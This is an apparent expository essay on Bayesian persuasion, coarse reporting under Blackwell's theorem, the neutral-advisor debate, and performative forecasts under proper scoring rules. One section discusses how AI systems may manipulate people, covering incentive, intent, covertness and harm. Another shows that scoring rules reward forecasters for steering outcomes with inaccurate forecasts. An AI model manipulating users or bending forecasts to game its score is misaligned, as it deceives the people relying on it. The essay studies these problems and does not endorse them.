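Suppose the adviser does not know how much assurance each patient needs, and a patient who thinks the treatment works with probability p accepts with probability p². If the adviser said nothing, 9% of patients would accept, compared with 15% under the test described above and 30% under full disclosure. Most of these patients accept only when they are nearly certain that the treatment works. If patients instead accepted with probability √p, 55% would accept when told nothing and still 30% under full disclosure, so the adviser would tell them nothing.

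Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which a lobbyist's stake in the outcome need not reduce what he discloses. A politician wants to match a policy to the state ω, so she chooses m, her expected value of ω. The lobbyist would prefer αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a policy more extreme than any she would choose and α measures how strongly he wants policy to respond to the facts. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one they prefer. The lobbyist's expected payoff is therefore (2α − 1)m² plus terms whose average no disclosure policy can change. If α is above ½, this payoff is convex in m, and he commissions a study that reveals everything. If α is below ½, it is concave, and he commissions no study.

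The extreme policy ω* drops out of the calculation. The politician's action equals her average belief, and Bayes plausibility fixes how high that belief is on average, so a lobbyist cannot raise her policy on average. He can affect only how closely it follows the facts. The same holds for the dosing adviser, whose bias of 1/20 is also a wish to raise her choice. With commitment, he would disclose everything whether he preferred higher or lower doses. By the test of whether the opposite preference would have changed his choice, he is not manipulating anyone, so his policy meets all four requirements even though he has a stake.

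In this model a lobbyist never funds a study slanted toward his side. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that industry-funded studies often do seem to favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that the lobbyist may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that the payoffs may differ from those in the example.

### When the two sides start from different priors

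Bayes plausibility describes the receiver's average belief as calculated from her own prior. A sender with a different prior will calculate a different average. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) consider two people who disagree about how likely an event is but agree about how a test for it works. They prove that each expects a more informative test to bring the other's belief, on average, closer to his or her own prior. (One test is more informative than another if adding noise to its results could reproduce the other's.) The theorem holds for two states and extends to more under conditions on how the priors and tests are ordered.

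Suppose the patient still thinks the treatment has a 0.3 probability of working, but the adviser thinks it is 0.6. The crude test is positive 90% of the time when the treatment works and 20% of the time when it does not.

| Policy | Patient's average belief, as the adviser expects it | Adviser's average belief, as the patient expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Crude test | 0.43 | 0.45 |
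| Full disclosure | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Under full disclosure, each side expects the other's belief to move, on average, all the way to its own. They can't both be right about the average, but they are right that full disclosure will end their disagreement. If the treatment works for 60% of patients, full disclosure will raise patients' average belief from 0.3 to 0.6. A sender who thinks people underrate his product can therefore expect to raise their average belief by telling them the truth, and he expects to raise it further the more he tells them.

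Different priors can reverse the sender's choice about whether to disclose. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. The bureaucrat's effort is a concave function of how good he expects the policy to be, so with a common prior no experiment raises his average effort. Suppose his effort is the square root of the probability he assigns to the policy being good, and his prior is 0.3. If he learns nothing, his effort is 0.55. A politician with the same prior expects full disclosure to produce an average effort of only 0.3, so she discloses nothing. A politician whose prior is 0.6 expects an average of 0.6 from full disclosure, so she prefers it to disclosing nothing. She can raise her expected average to about 0.63 with a test that every bad policy fails and 92% of good ones pass, because the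 bureaucrat then makes some effort even after a failure.

### A receiver who judges by the worst case

The receiver in *Identification Design* has no prior for her beliefs to average to. In the earlier example, a researcher persuaded a cautious policymaker to adopt an inferior treatment by publishing accurate figures for treatment and outcome and leaving out a background characteristic. Rosenthal shows that the researcher can do this while hiding much less. He publishes all three variables and conceals only the outcomes of untreated subjects in one background group. These subjects make up a tenth of the sample but include every untreated subject who did well. The policymaker can work out that the average outcome with treatment is exactly 0.125. The true average without treatment is 0.25, but it would be zero if all the subjects with hidden outcomes had done badly. She cannot rule that out,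 so she adopts the treatment.

An action's floor is its worst-case payoff before any disclosure. The researcher can get her to take any action, whatever the data, if and only if all actions have the same floor.

For one direction of the proof, suppose treatment has a lower floor than no treatment. Then in some possible worlds treatment is worth less than the floor of no treatment. Accurate disclosure never excludes the truth, so in those worlds the worst case for treatment is at most its true value, and the decision-maker will never choose it. The other direction is easiest to see in models of treatment effects, where the floors are all equal because the decision-maker cannot exclude the worst outcome for any treatment before seeing data. The researcher reveals exactly how good his favoured treatment is and leaves open one possibility in which every other treatment produces the worst outcome.

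A difference in cost breaks this equality. If the treatment in the example cost 0.15, its true value would be −0.025, while refusing it could never yield less than zero, so no disclosure could persuade her to treat. At a cost of 0.05, the true value would be 0.075, and hiding the one group's outcomes would still persuade her. Unequal floors therefore prevent the researcher from manipulating her choice in some cases but not in others.

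In the certificate market, the seller had to disclose everything because the buyer assumed the worst about anything withheld. Here the same suspicion helps the researcher, because the evidence he withholds supports the alternative.

Selective reporting of this kind happens in practice. Rosenthal cites a study by Lenz and Sahn of observational papers in a political science journal. More than 30% of the papers reached statistical significance only by adding control variables, and they didn't disclose or justify the resulting increase in the estimated effect. Rosenthal mentions registering trials and analysis plans as a restraint, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow mention trial registration as a way for a sender to commit. Registration does both. It stops a researcher from deciding what to report after seeing the data, as Rosenthal's researcher does, but it doesn't stop the adviser, who chose his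 test before there were any data.

### Four tests of manipulation

These results let us compare several formal tests of whether a policy manipulates. The table applies them to full disclosure and to the adviser's test, which has a false positive rate of three in seven.

| Test | Full disclosure | The adviser's test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender lie? | No | No |
| Does he shift her average belief? | Not if they share a prior | Not if they share a prior |
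| Does he change what she does? | Yes, in 30% of cases | Yes, in 60% of cases |
| Did he choose the policy to get the action he prefers? | Depends on his reasons | Yes |

The first two tests do not distinguish between the policies. The second also gives the wrong answer when priors differ, since it would classify a sender as manipulative for correcting the receiver's mistake.

The third test is close to a common starting point in philosophy. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting someone to do what she was not initially inclined to do. As a complete definition, this would count all useful advice as manipulation. One could instead ask whether the patient acts as she would if she knew everything. Full disclosure passes by definition, and the adviser's test fails in the 30% of cases where she accepts a treatment that does not work. But a disinterested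 adviser who says nothing also fails, because his patients turn down treatments that would have helped them. On that reading, avoiding manipulation amounts to full disclosure.

That leaves the sender's reasons, which are hard to observe and may not exist in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or votes for a candidate. It may settle on methods that people would call manipulative in a human, although neither the algorithm nor its designer intended them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the question into four parts:

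- An incentive exists if influencing people increases the reward a system receives in training.
- Intent exists if the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm is commonly measured against what would have happened otherwise.

To test for intent, they suggest using Kenton and colleagues' method of changing how a system's actions affect the world and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. This is nearly the same as asking whether a sender would have chosen a different policy if he had preferred the opposite action, and it doesn't require access to the system's internal states.

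The adviser has both the incentive and the intent. Whether he does harm depends on what his policy is compared with. Of every 100 patients, 30 are worse off and 30 better off than under silence, while 30 are worse off and none better off than under full disclosure. His policy is not covert, since every patient knows the test, its error rate and his fee.

### Is a receiver who understands the policy manipulated?

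A serious objection to calling the patient a victim of manipulation is that the adviser does not act covertly. She knows exactly how he designed the test and why. She draws the right conclusion from each result and is free to ignore it. On average, she does no worse than if he had said nothing.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, define manipulation as hidden influence. Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes up their definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on manipulative tactics in language models, contrasts manipulation with influence through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate. A positive result gives a person such a reason because it raises the probability of success from 0.3 to 0.5.

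But some of what people call manipulation isn't covert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually obvious to their targets, and that selecting which true information to present may be manipulative. Two of the accounts it describes fit the adviser well. Moti Gorin takes manipulation to be influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it leaves the target's rationality intact. The adviser built his test to come back positive for 30 patients who have no reason to accept. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to act on reasons to undermine her efforts to respond to them well. The adviser depends on the patient's reasoning in this way, because his plan fails if she gets the arithmetic wrong and refuses.

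The objection shows that the patient holds no false belief about the policy and that she is no worse off on average than without an adviser. It doesn't show that the policy is non-manipulative in the sense used here, which concerns why the adviser chose it. Understanding the policy doesn't improve her position either. She knows that a better test was possible and that he chose this one because it leaves her indifferent, but when the result arrives, it is the only result she can use to decide.

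The patient would do better if she could commit in advance to refusing unless the probability of success was at least 0.8. The adviser's best test would then produce fewer false positives, and she would accept in 37.5% of cases and gain 0.225 on average, instead of zero. If she insisted on certainty, he could do no better than full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that full disclosure is always an equilibrium when both sides can commit and there is a worst possible outcome for the sender. The rule is hard to keep, because a patient who has just learned that her chances are 75% would rather accept. A regulator with a published standard of evidence could keep to it more easily than a single patient.

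## Can a short report be neutral between the decisions it may be used for?

The adviser who designed his test to win acceptances did so for a fee. Without the fee he would have no reason to slant his report, and with unlimited messages he could say exactly what he believed and meet all four requirements. But many advisers have to be brief. A weather warning comes in a few colours, a safety committee either approves a product or doesn't, and a short explanation of an AI model's output leaves out most of the computation behind it. An adviser with few messages must sometimes use the same message for more than one belief. Even if he doesn't care how his report is used, his readers don't all want the same beliefs grouped together.

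### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as useful as another to every reader, whatever she has to decide. The answer depends on noise. One source is a garbling of another if someone could imitate it by taking each message s from the better source and replacing it with a message s′, drawn from a lottery that depends on s but not on the true state. In symbols, a policy π′ is a garbling of π if

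π′(s′ | ω) = Σₛ γ(s′ | s) π(s | ω),

where γ(s′ | s) is the chance of replacing s with s′. Merging two messages is the simplest kind of garbling, in which γ replaces both with the same word.

By Blackwell's theorem, π is at least as useful as π′ to every Bayesian reader, whatever her prior and payoffs, exactly when π′ is a garbling of π. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original. He proved the converse only for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the general result for sources with finitely many outcomes and gave a new proof that does not require finitely many outcomes.

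*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates garbling with a test that gives the right answer three times in four. Running it once is the same as running it twice, independently, and forgetting the second result, so two runs are at least as useful as one to everybody, but not always more useful. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to work or fail, and a patient accepts it if she believes the probability that it works is at least 0.5. Two positive results raise her belief to 0.9, two negative results lower it to 0.1, and mixed results leave it at 0.5, where she is indifferent. On average, she does no better than with one run. A patient who accepts only at 0.8 or above gains from the second run, because one positive result would raise her belief only to 0.75.

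One direction of the proof is short. A reader who receives messages from π can run the lottery γ herself and then act as she would have acted on π′. The better source therefore permits every strategy that the noisier one permits, so she can achieve at least as much with it. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this property of the strategies as a third condition equivalent to the first two.

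Conversely, if π′ is not a garbling of π, at least one possible reader prefers π′. Suppose a reader must name one of the messages of π′. Her way of answering produces a table with the chance of each answer in each state. If she receives π′ and repeats the message, the table is π′ itself. If she receives π, she can produce only garblings of π, so she cannot produce π′. The tables she can produce from π form a closed and bounded set, which is also convex because she can randomise between any two ways of answering. A plane therefore separates this set from π′. The plane's coefficients give a number for each pair of answer and state, and the sum of a table's entries weighted by these numbers is higher for π′ than for any table she can produce from π. If those numbers are her payoffs and she thinks the states equally likely, she does strictly better with π′.

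In most pairs of sources, neither is a garbling of the other, so some readers would prefer one source and some would prefer the other.

### What merging costs

Suppose the treatment either works or fails, and a reader accepts it when the probability that it works is above her threshold t. Her payoffs from accepting are scaled to be 1 − t if it works and −t if it fails, and her payoff from refusing is zero. If the treatment works with probability p, her expected payoff from accepting is therefore p − t.

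Suppose one message leaves her with belief p and another with a higher belief q, and they arrive with probabilities w and w′. If her threshold t lies between p and q, she refuses after the first message and accepts after the second. If the adviser merges the two messages, she must act the same way in both cases. If she accepts, she loses w(t − p) on the cases she should have refused. If she refuses, she gives up w′(q − t) on the cases she should have accepted. She will choose the smaller loss, but both are positive.

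Merging therefore hurts every reader whose threshold lies between the two beliefs. It hurts nobody else, since a reader with a threshold outside that range would have acted the same way after either message. Merging two messages that lead to the same belief hurts no one.

With two states, a report that hurts no threshold reader hurts no reader at all. This is because the best payoff a reader can expect in any decision problem is a convex function of her belief, and every convex function on the interval from 0 to 1 is a straight line plus a weighted mixture of threshold payoffs. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) uses this decomposition, and Blackwell relied on essentially the same one in 1951.

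No policy can be best for every reader unless it has at least as many messages as the adviser has possible beliefs. With fewer messages, at least two beliefs must sometimes share a message, and a reader whose threshold lies between them does worse than if she knew the adviser's belief. Yet two messages, "above your threshold" and "below it", would have been enough for her alone. A shorter report can still be true, and an adviser with no stake is not manipulating anyone, but if he gives up full disclosure, he also gives up neutrality between decisions.

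### Two words for three beliefs

Suppose the adviser's probability that the treatment works is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances, and he can say only "likely" or "unlikely". One policy is to say "likely" at 0.5 and 0.9. A reader who knows the policy then takes "likely" to mean 0.7 and "unlikely" to mean 0.1. The other natural policy is to say "unlikely" at 0.1 and 0.5, which makes "unlikely" mean 0.3 and "likely" mean 0.9. The table gives the average payoffs of two readers, one who acts when the probability is above 0.4 and one who acts when it is above 0.6.

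| Report | Reader who acts above 0.4 | Reader who acts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0 |
| Exact probability | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Top two merged | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| Bottom two merged | 0.167 | 0.100 |

The first reader wants to act at both 0.5 and 0.9, so she loses nothing when the report merges these two beliefs into "likely". The second reader also acts when she hears "likely", because 0.7 is above her threshold, but half the time the adviser's probability was only 0.5, and she would not have acted if she had known. If the report merges the bottom two beliefs instead, the second reader acts only at 0.9, as she wants to, but the first reader fails to act at 0.5.

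The same word can also mislead two readers in opposite directions. When "likely" means 70%, a reader who acts only above 80% never acts, and misses the cases where the adviser was 90% sure.

The adviser might try to be even-handed by tossing a coin to choose between "likely" and "unlikely" when his probability is 0.5. "Likely" would then mean about 0.77 and "unlikely" about 0.23. The two readers in the table would each lose 0.017 compared with an exact report, and the largest loss for any reader would fall from 0.067 to 0.044. But the coin hurts every reader with a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, except one at exactly 0.5, while merging the top two probabilities hurts only those with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. If thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss would be 0.018 with the coin and 0.013 with either merger. Whether the coin is fairer depends on how much weight is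 given to a large loss for some readers against a small loss for more of them.

A numerical measure of lost information doesn't avoid this choice. Brier's rule, for example, penalises the squared error of a forecast. Either merger raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.027, which is twice the average loss over readers with evenly spread thresholds. Using Brier's rule to pick a merger therefore gives every threshold equal weight, and a test that judges forecasts for many decision-makers at once faces the same disagreement among them. If the middle belief were 0.6 instead of 0.5, merging the top two beliefs would raise the penalty less, because they are closer together, but a reader who acts above 0.7 would still lose half the value of an exact report. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* notes that a measure such as variance ranks every pair of sources, so it cannot agree with Blackwell's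 ordering, which leaves many pairs unranked.

### The dispute over neutral advice

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether an expert can inform a decision without taking a side in it. *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos 2023) uses the term "neutral advisor ideal" for the view that scientists should supply value-free information and leave decisions to officials. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) gives the best-known argument against this view. Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. To accept one, a scientist must decide that it is probable enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner would want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This problem is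 usually called inductive risk, a name that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, traces to Carl Hempel.

Rudner's scientist can say only "accept" or "reject" to cover a whole range of probabilities. When readers have different thresholds, the theorem supports Rudner's argument, because the scientist serves some readers better than others wherever he puts the cutoff. This happens even if he chooses the cutoff by habit, without consciously making an ethical judgment.

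Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied with his value-free ideal, under which scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses but neither accept nor reject them. His main reason is close to the argument about merging. A scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis that a vaccine is free of live virus who will receive the vaccine. A scientific law is relevant to many different choices, and a mistake would be more serious in some than in others, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all.

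Jeffrey also observes that most actions, unlike bets, don't come in degrees. Someone who is 80% sure that the ice will hold either skates on it or doesn't. A two-word report would therefore be good enough for a single skater, but a cautious skater and a reckless one need different cutoffs, and only a report of the probability suits both. If Jeffrey's scientist has a message for each probability he might hold, the theorem supports Jeffrey's conclusion too. Jeffrey and Rudner reach opposite conclusions largely because they assume different sets of messages.

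Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists should just report probabilities. He said that settling on a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgment. In the model, an adviser has a degree of belief and reports it, without first deciding that the figure is probable enough to accept. If he is unsure which of two figures the evidence supports, he can average them without accepting either. Blackwell's theorem does not address the criticism that the choice of methods involves value judgments, because it takes the adviser's beliefs as given.

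Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's critics had a point, but revives Rudner's conclusion by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must report. Advisers may hold finely graded beliefs, but they have to report them on the scale the policy process uses, which is often coarse. They are then like the adviser with two words and three beliefs. Steele's argument doesn't require that scientists accept hypotheses, so Jeffrey's reply answers it only if the scale can be made as fine as the beliefs. Similarly, Majszak (2025), in *Beyond values*, quotes the latest assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as acknowledging that social values are implicit in many choices about how to communicate climate science.

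Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by arguing that scientists can avoid deciding how much risk of error is acceptable if they hedge carefully. A scientist who is unsure of a precise claim can retreat to a weaker one, such as a range, until no reasonable doubt remains. Betz considers the ideal politically important, and Majszak quotes his view that it leaves collective goals to democratic institutions and not to "a handful of experts".

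Hedging protects truthfulness: an adviser who believes 0.5 or 0.9 reports his belief truthfully when he says "the probability is at least 0.5". But this sentence merges 0.5 and 0.9, just as "likely" did, and does the same harm to the reader who acts above 0.6. "At most 0.5" would be equally truthful for the lower two beliefs and would favour her instead. If the adviser's hedges can be as precise as his beliefs, Betz is right, and Betz's position is close to Jeffrey's. If the report must be short, an adviser who hedges no longer has to decide how much error to risk, but he must still choose which differences in belief to preserve.

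All four positions are about how an adviser answers a question someone has already asked. Roussos points out that scientists also help officials decide which questions matter and what the options are. The theorem takes the states as given, so even an unlimited vocabulary would not make an adviser neutral if he had chosen to report on the wrong thing.

### Ways around the limit

A short report can be neutral among readers whose thresholds fall in only a few of the gaps between neighbouring beliefs. For example, merging 0.5 and 0.9 hurts nobody if all the readers have thresholds below 0.5. A report with k words allows k − 1 cuts, and each cut serves all the thresholds in one gap. A law that sets a single safety standard for every buyer would therefore make a two-word certificate sufficient, but it would impose that standard on buyers who would have chosen another.

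The obvious remedy is a richer scale. Suppose the adviser's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and he has k words that cover equal ranges. The readers who lose most are those with thresholds in the middle of a range, and they lose 1/(8k²) on average. With two words this is 0.031, and with ten it is 0.00125. (For a sender with a stake, *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) proves that adding a message to k existing ones raises the value he can obtain by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). With eleven messages, a twelfth can add at most 20%.)

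These small figures can be misleading, however. On the ten-word scale, the top word covers probabilities from 0.9 to 1 and means 0.95 on average. A reader who acts only above 0.95 gets nothing from the scale because no word would lead her to act, although an exact report would have told her when to act. Her loss is only 0.00125 in units where the gain from success and the loss from failure add to 1, but if she is deciding whether a drug is lethal, those units may be very large. An adviser could help her by using more words near the top of the scale and fewer in the middle, but this would again favour some readers over others. Longer scales take more effort to learn and read.

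Another remedy is to ask the reader for her threshold. Two words are then enough, however many beliefs the adviser might hold. This works well for a doctor with one patient, but less well for a published report, whose author can't consult everyone who may use it later. The reader must also know her own threshold, and she will need a new report if her aims change. She should also be sure that the adviser has no stake in her decision, since the adviser with a fee used his patient's threshold against her.

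Publishing the merging rule helps differently, by ensuring that a reader who reasons correctly does no worse than if the adviser had said nothing. Suppose the adviser says "likely" at both 0.5 and 0.9, and the reader who acts above 0.8 wrongly assumes that the word means 0.9. She acts on it and loses 0.067 on average, whereas without any report she would have refused and lost nothing. If she knows the rule, she ignores the word. Publication doesn't recover the merged information, and the losses in the table remain because both readers there already know the rule. It does let people object to the cut, or let an elected body choose it. That would answer Betz's worry about experts setting collective goals, though readers on the wrong side of the cut would lose as much as before.

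The adviser can also write a separate report for each reader. He could send the reader who acts above 0.4 a report that merges the top two beliefs, and the reader who acts above 0.6 one that merges the bottom two. Both would then do as well as if they knew his exact probability. But he has to know which reader is which, and write and maintain two reports. Anyone who knows the rules and sees both reports can also work out his exact probability. For example, "likely" in the first and "unlikely" in the second can only mean 0.5. Someone who sees both without knowing the rules may think he has contradicted himself.

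## Can a forecast be honest when announcing it changes the outcome?

Public forecasts often change the probabilities they describe, unlike the statements of the adviser who had only two words. A newspaper that predicts a run on a bank may prompt depositors to withdraw their money, and a warning of a Covid wave may lead officials to prevent it. Suppose that when a forecaster announces the probability p, the event happens with probability f(p), where f is called the reaction function.

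To be truthful, the forecaster must announce a probability p that he will still believe once people have heard it. If f(p) is what he will believe after announcing p, then p must equal f(p), which makes p a fixed point of f. There may be no fixed point, or there may be several, in which case the forecaster's choice among them affects what happens. Even when there is exactly one, a proper scoring rule may give him a higher expected score for announcing something else.

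### When an accurate public forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, replied with proofs that an accurate public forecast exists if people's reaction to it is continuous and the quantity being forecast is bounded.

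For a single event, a graph is enough to prove this. The horizontal axis shows the announced forecast and the vertical axis shows the resulting probability, both from 0 to 1. Accurate forecasts are the points on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. Because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, the curve f cannot be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0 or above it at a forecast of 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends the argument to several quantities at once.

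In Grunberg and Modigliani's market model, suppliers' expectations depend on the public forecast. Suppose that farmers who expect a price of E grow enough to make the actual price 120 − E/2. Without a forecast, they expect 100, so the price will be 70. A forecaster who privately predicts 70 will be right. If he publishes that forecast and the farmers believe him, they will grow less and the price will be 85. But if he publishes 80 and they believe him, the price will be 80.

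Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this forecaster must know the whole reaction to his forecast, including how far people will believe him. If the farmers' expectations settle halfway between his number and their own 100, the accurate public forecast is 76. If he publishes 80 because he thinks they believe him fully, the price will be 75.

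In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after mistakes and are of two kinds. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. When there are enough hermits, an accurate public forecast is possible whenever an accurate private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe him. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, an accurate public forecast may be possible even though an accurate private one is not.

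### Reactions that jump

The proof that an accurate forecast exists fails if the true probability can jump as the forecast changes, skipping the point where the two would be equal. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simple case. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a Covid wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave, which is otherwise certain. A forecast of 50% or less therefore makes the true probability 100%, and a higher forecast makes it 0%, so no forecast is accurate.

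Jumps like this are common because people often act on thresholds. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cutoff. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in models of otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that the burden of Simon's proof is not really mathematical. The theorem does leave open whether people react continuously, which is a question about society.

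When a small change in a forecast abruptly changes the outcome, a forecaster who randomises can be accurate, but only on average. Suppose a Covid wave always follows an announced chance of 50% and never follows one of 50.1%. If he tosses a coin each time to choose between the two announcements, waves occur about half the time, which almost exactly matches his average forecast. But he knows after each toss whether a wave will come, so neither announcement is truthful.

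Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can pass a wide class of calibration tests no matter how people react to them. The tests must treat nearly equal forecasts nearly the same way, so they cannot distinguish 50% from 50.1%. Existing algorithms can learn such forecasts efficiently from repeated outcomes, without knowing how people will react.

Passing these tests does not make a forecast useful. In Perdomo's example, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Randomising between 50% and a slightly higher number passes the tests, but the average squared error is about 0.25, as bad as the worst fixed forecast. A forecaster who always announced 0 would fail the tests by one percentage point, but the average squared error would be only 0.01, because the event would happen only 1% of the time.

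### Choosing among accurate forecasts

A continuous curve can cross the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper whose readers use its forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

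so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. The newspaper can make a run unlikely or very likely and be right either way. Depositors who want to keep their savings in the bank are better off with 10%, and a speculator who has bet against the bank is better off with 90%. In a setting where the report does not affect its subject, a forecaster who told the truth served every reader equally. Here he can tell the truth and still favour some readers' aims over others', so accuracy no longer secures neutrality toward decisions.

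A scoring rule can influence which accurate forecast a forecaster chooses. Under Brier's rule, an accurate forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). This is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, and 0.24 at 60%, so a forecaster who considered only accurate forecasts would be indifferent between forecasting a 10% and a 90% chance of a run. If he is also fined 0.1 whenever a run occurs, his expected penalty rises by 0.01 at 10% and by 0.09 at 90%, so he prefers 10%. The rule is still proper, because the fine would not affect his report if forecasts had no influence. A bonus for runs would also be proper and would make him prefer 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, when there are two possible outcomes, a proper rule always favours either the lowest or the highest of the accurate forecasts. They suggest using an accurate forecaster only where there is a single, desirable fixed point.

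### Why the best-paid forecast is usually inaccurate

Suppose some patients are about to take a painkiller that works better for those who expect it to. An adviser announces a probability of relief, which they take at face value, and the true probability becomes f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only accurate forecast is 0.4. The adviser earns no fee and doesn't care whether the patients get relief. He wants only to minimise his expected penalty under Brier's rule, which is

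f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The forecaster's penalty is 0.24 if he announces the accurate forecast. He gets the lowest penalty, 0.20, by announcing 0, but that announcement lowers the patients' chance of relief to 20%.

The expected penalty is (p − f(p))², the squared distance between the announced and true probabilities, plus f(p)(1 − f(p)), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

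| Announced | True probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

When a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the forecaster can reduce his inaccuracy but not the outcome's unpredictability. When it does, he can reduce both, and he accepts some inaccuracy to make the outcome more predictable. A rule meant to reward honesty therefore gives a stake in the outcome to a forecaster who otherwise had none.

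This trade is especially attractive near an accurate forecast. If the adviser lowers his forecast from 0.4 to 0.38, the true probability falls to 0.39. Inaccuracy adds only 0.0001 to his expected penalty, while greater predictability reduces it by 0.0021. Under Brier's rule, an accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can minimize his expected penalty only if the reaction to the forecast is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 0.5, where a small change in probability hardly affects predictability.

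Other scoring rules have the same problem. The logarithmic rule penalizes the forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, so announcing 0 would risk an infinite penalty. The adviser would instead announce about 0.18, and the true probability would be about 0.29. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which p is the only accurate forecast but an inaccurate forecast has a better expected score. They also show that such cases are typical. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has the best expected score.

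The result is different for a forecaster who predicts a quantity, such as inflation, and knows exactly how people will react. *Forecasting with Feedback (2023)* finds that the forecast that minimizes his expected squared error is then unbiased, but that it is generally biased when the reaction is uncertain. Suppose inflation will be 4 points above target if a central bank does nothing, and the bank lowers it by 1 point for each point above target in the forecast. A forecast of 2 points above target is accurate, and it also minimizes expected squared error because the forecaster cannot make inflation any more predictable. Now suppose the bank is equally likely to lower inflation by 0 or 2 points for each point forecast. A higher forecast makes inflation less predictable because it magnifies the difference between the two reactions. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing 1.6, although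 inflation will then average 2.4 points above target.

### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on how strongly the event reacts to the forecast. Let L be a limit on the steepness of f, so that moving the forecast by some amount moves the true probability by at most L times as much. For Brier's rule and two outcomes, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove amounts to

|f(p) − p| ≤ L |p − ½|,

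where p is the best-paid forecast. The error is therefore at most L/2. In the painkiller example L is 0.5 and the adviser announces 0, so the bound is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2. If the reaction were half as steep, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, the accurate forecast would still be 0.4. The adviser would announce 0.35, the true probability would be 0.3875, and the error of 0.0375 would equal the bound.

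When L is below 1, there is only one accurate forecast, and the forecast that pays the most differs from it by at most L/(1 − L) times |p − ½|. A weak reaction therefore limits both errors.

With more outcomes, the errors are usually smaller than the corresponding bound but still substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear reactions with five outcomes under a scoring rule equivalent to Brier's. The distance between the announced and true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. These are toy models, so they do not show how large such errors would be in a real market or election.

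### Scoring rules that shrink the error

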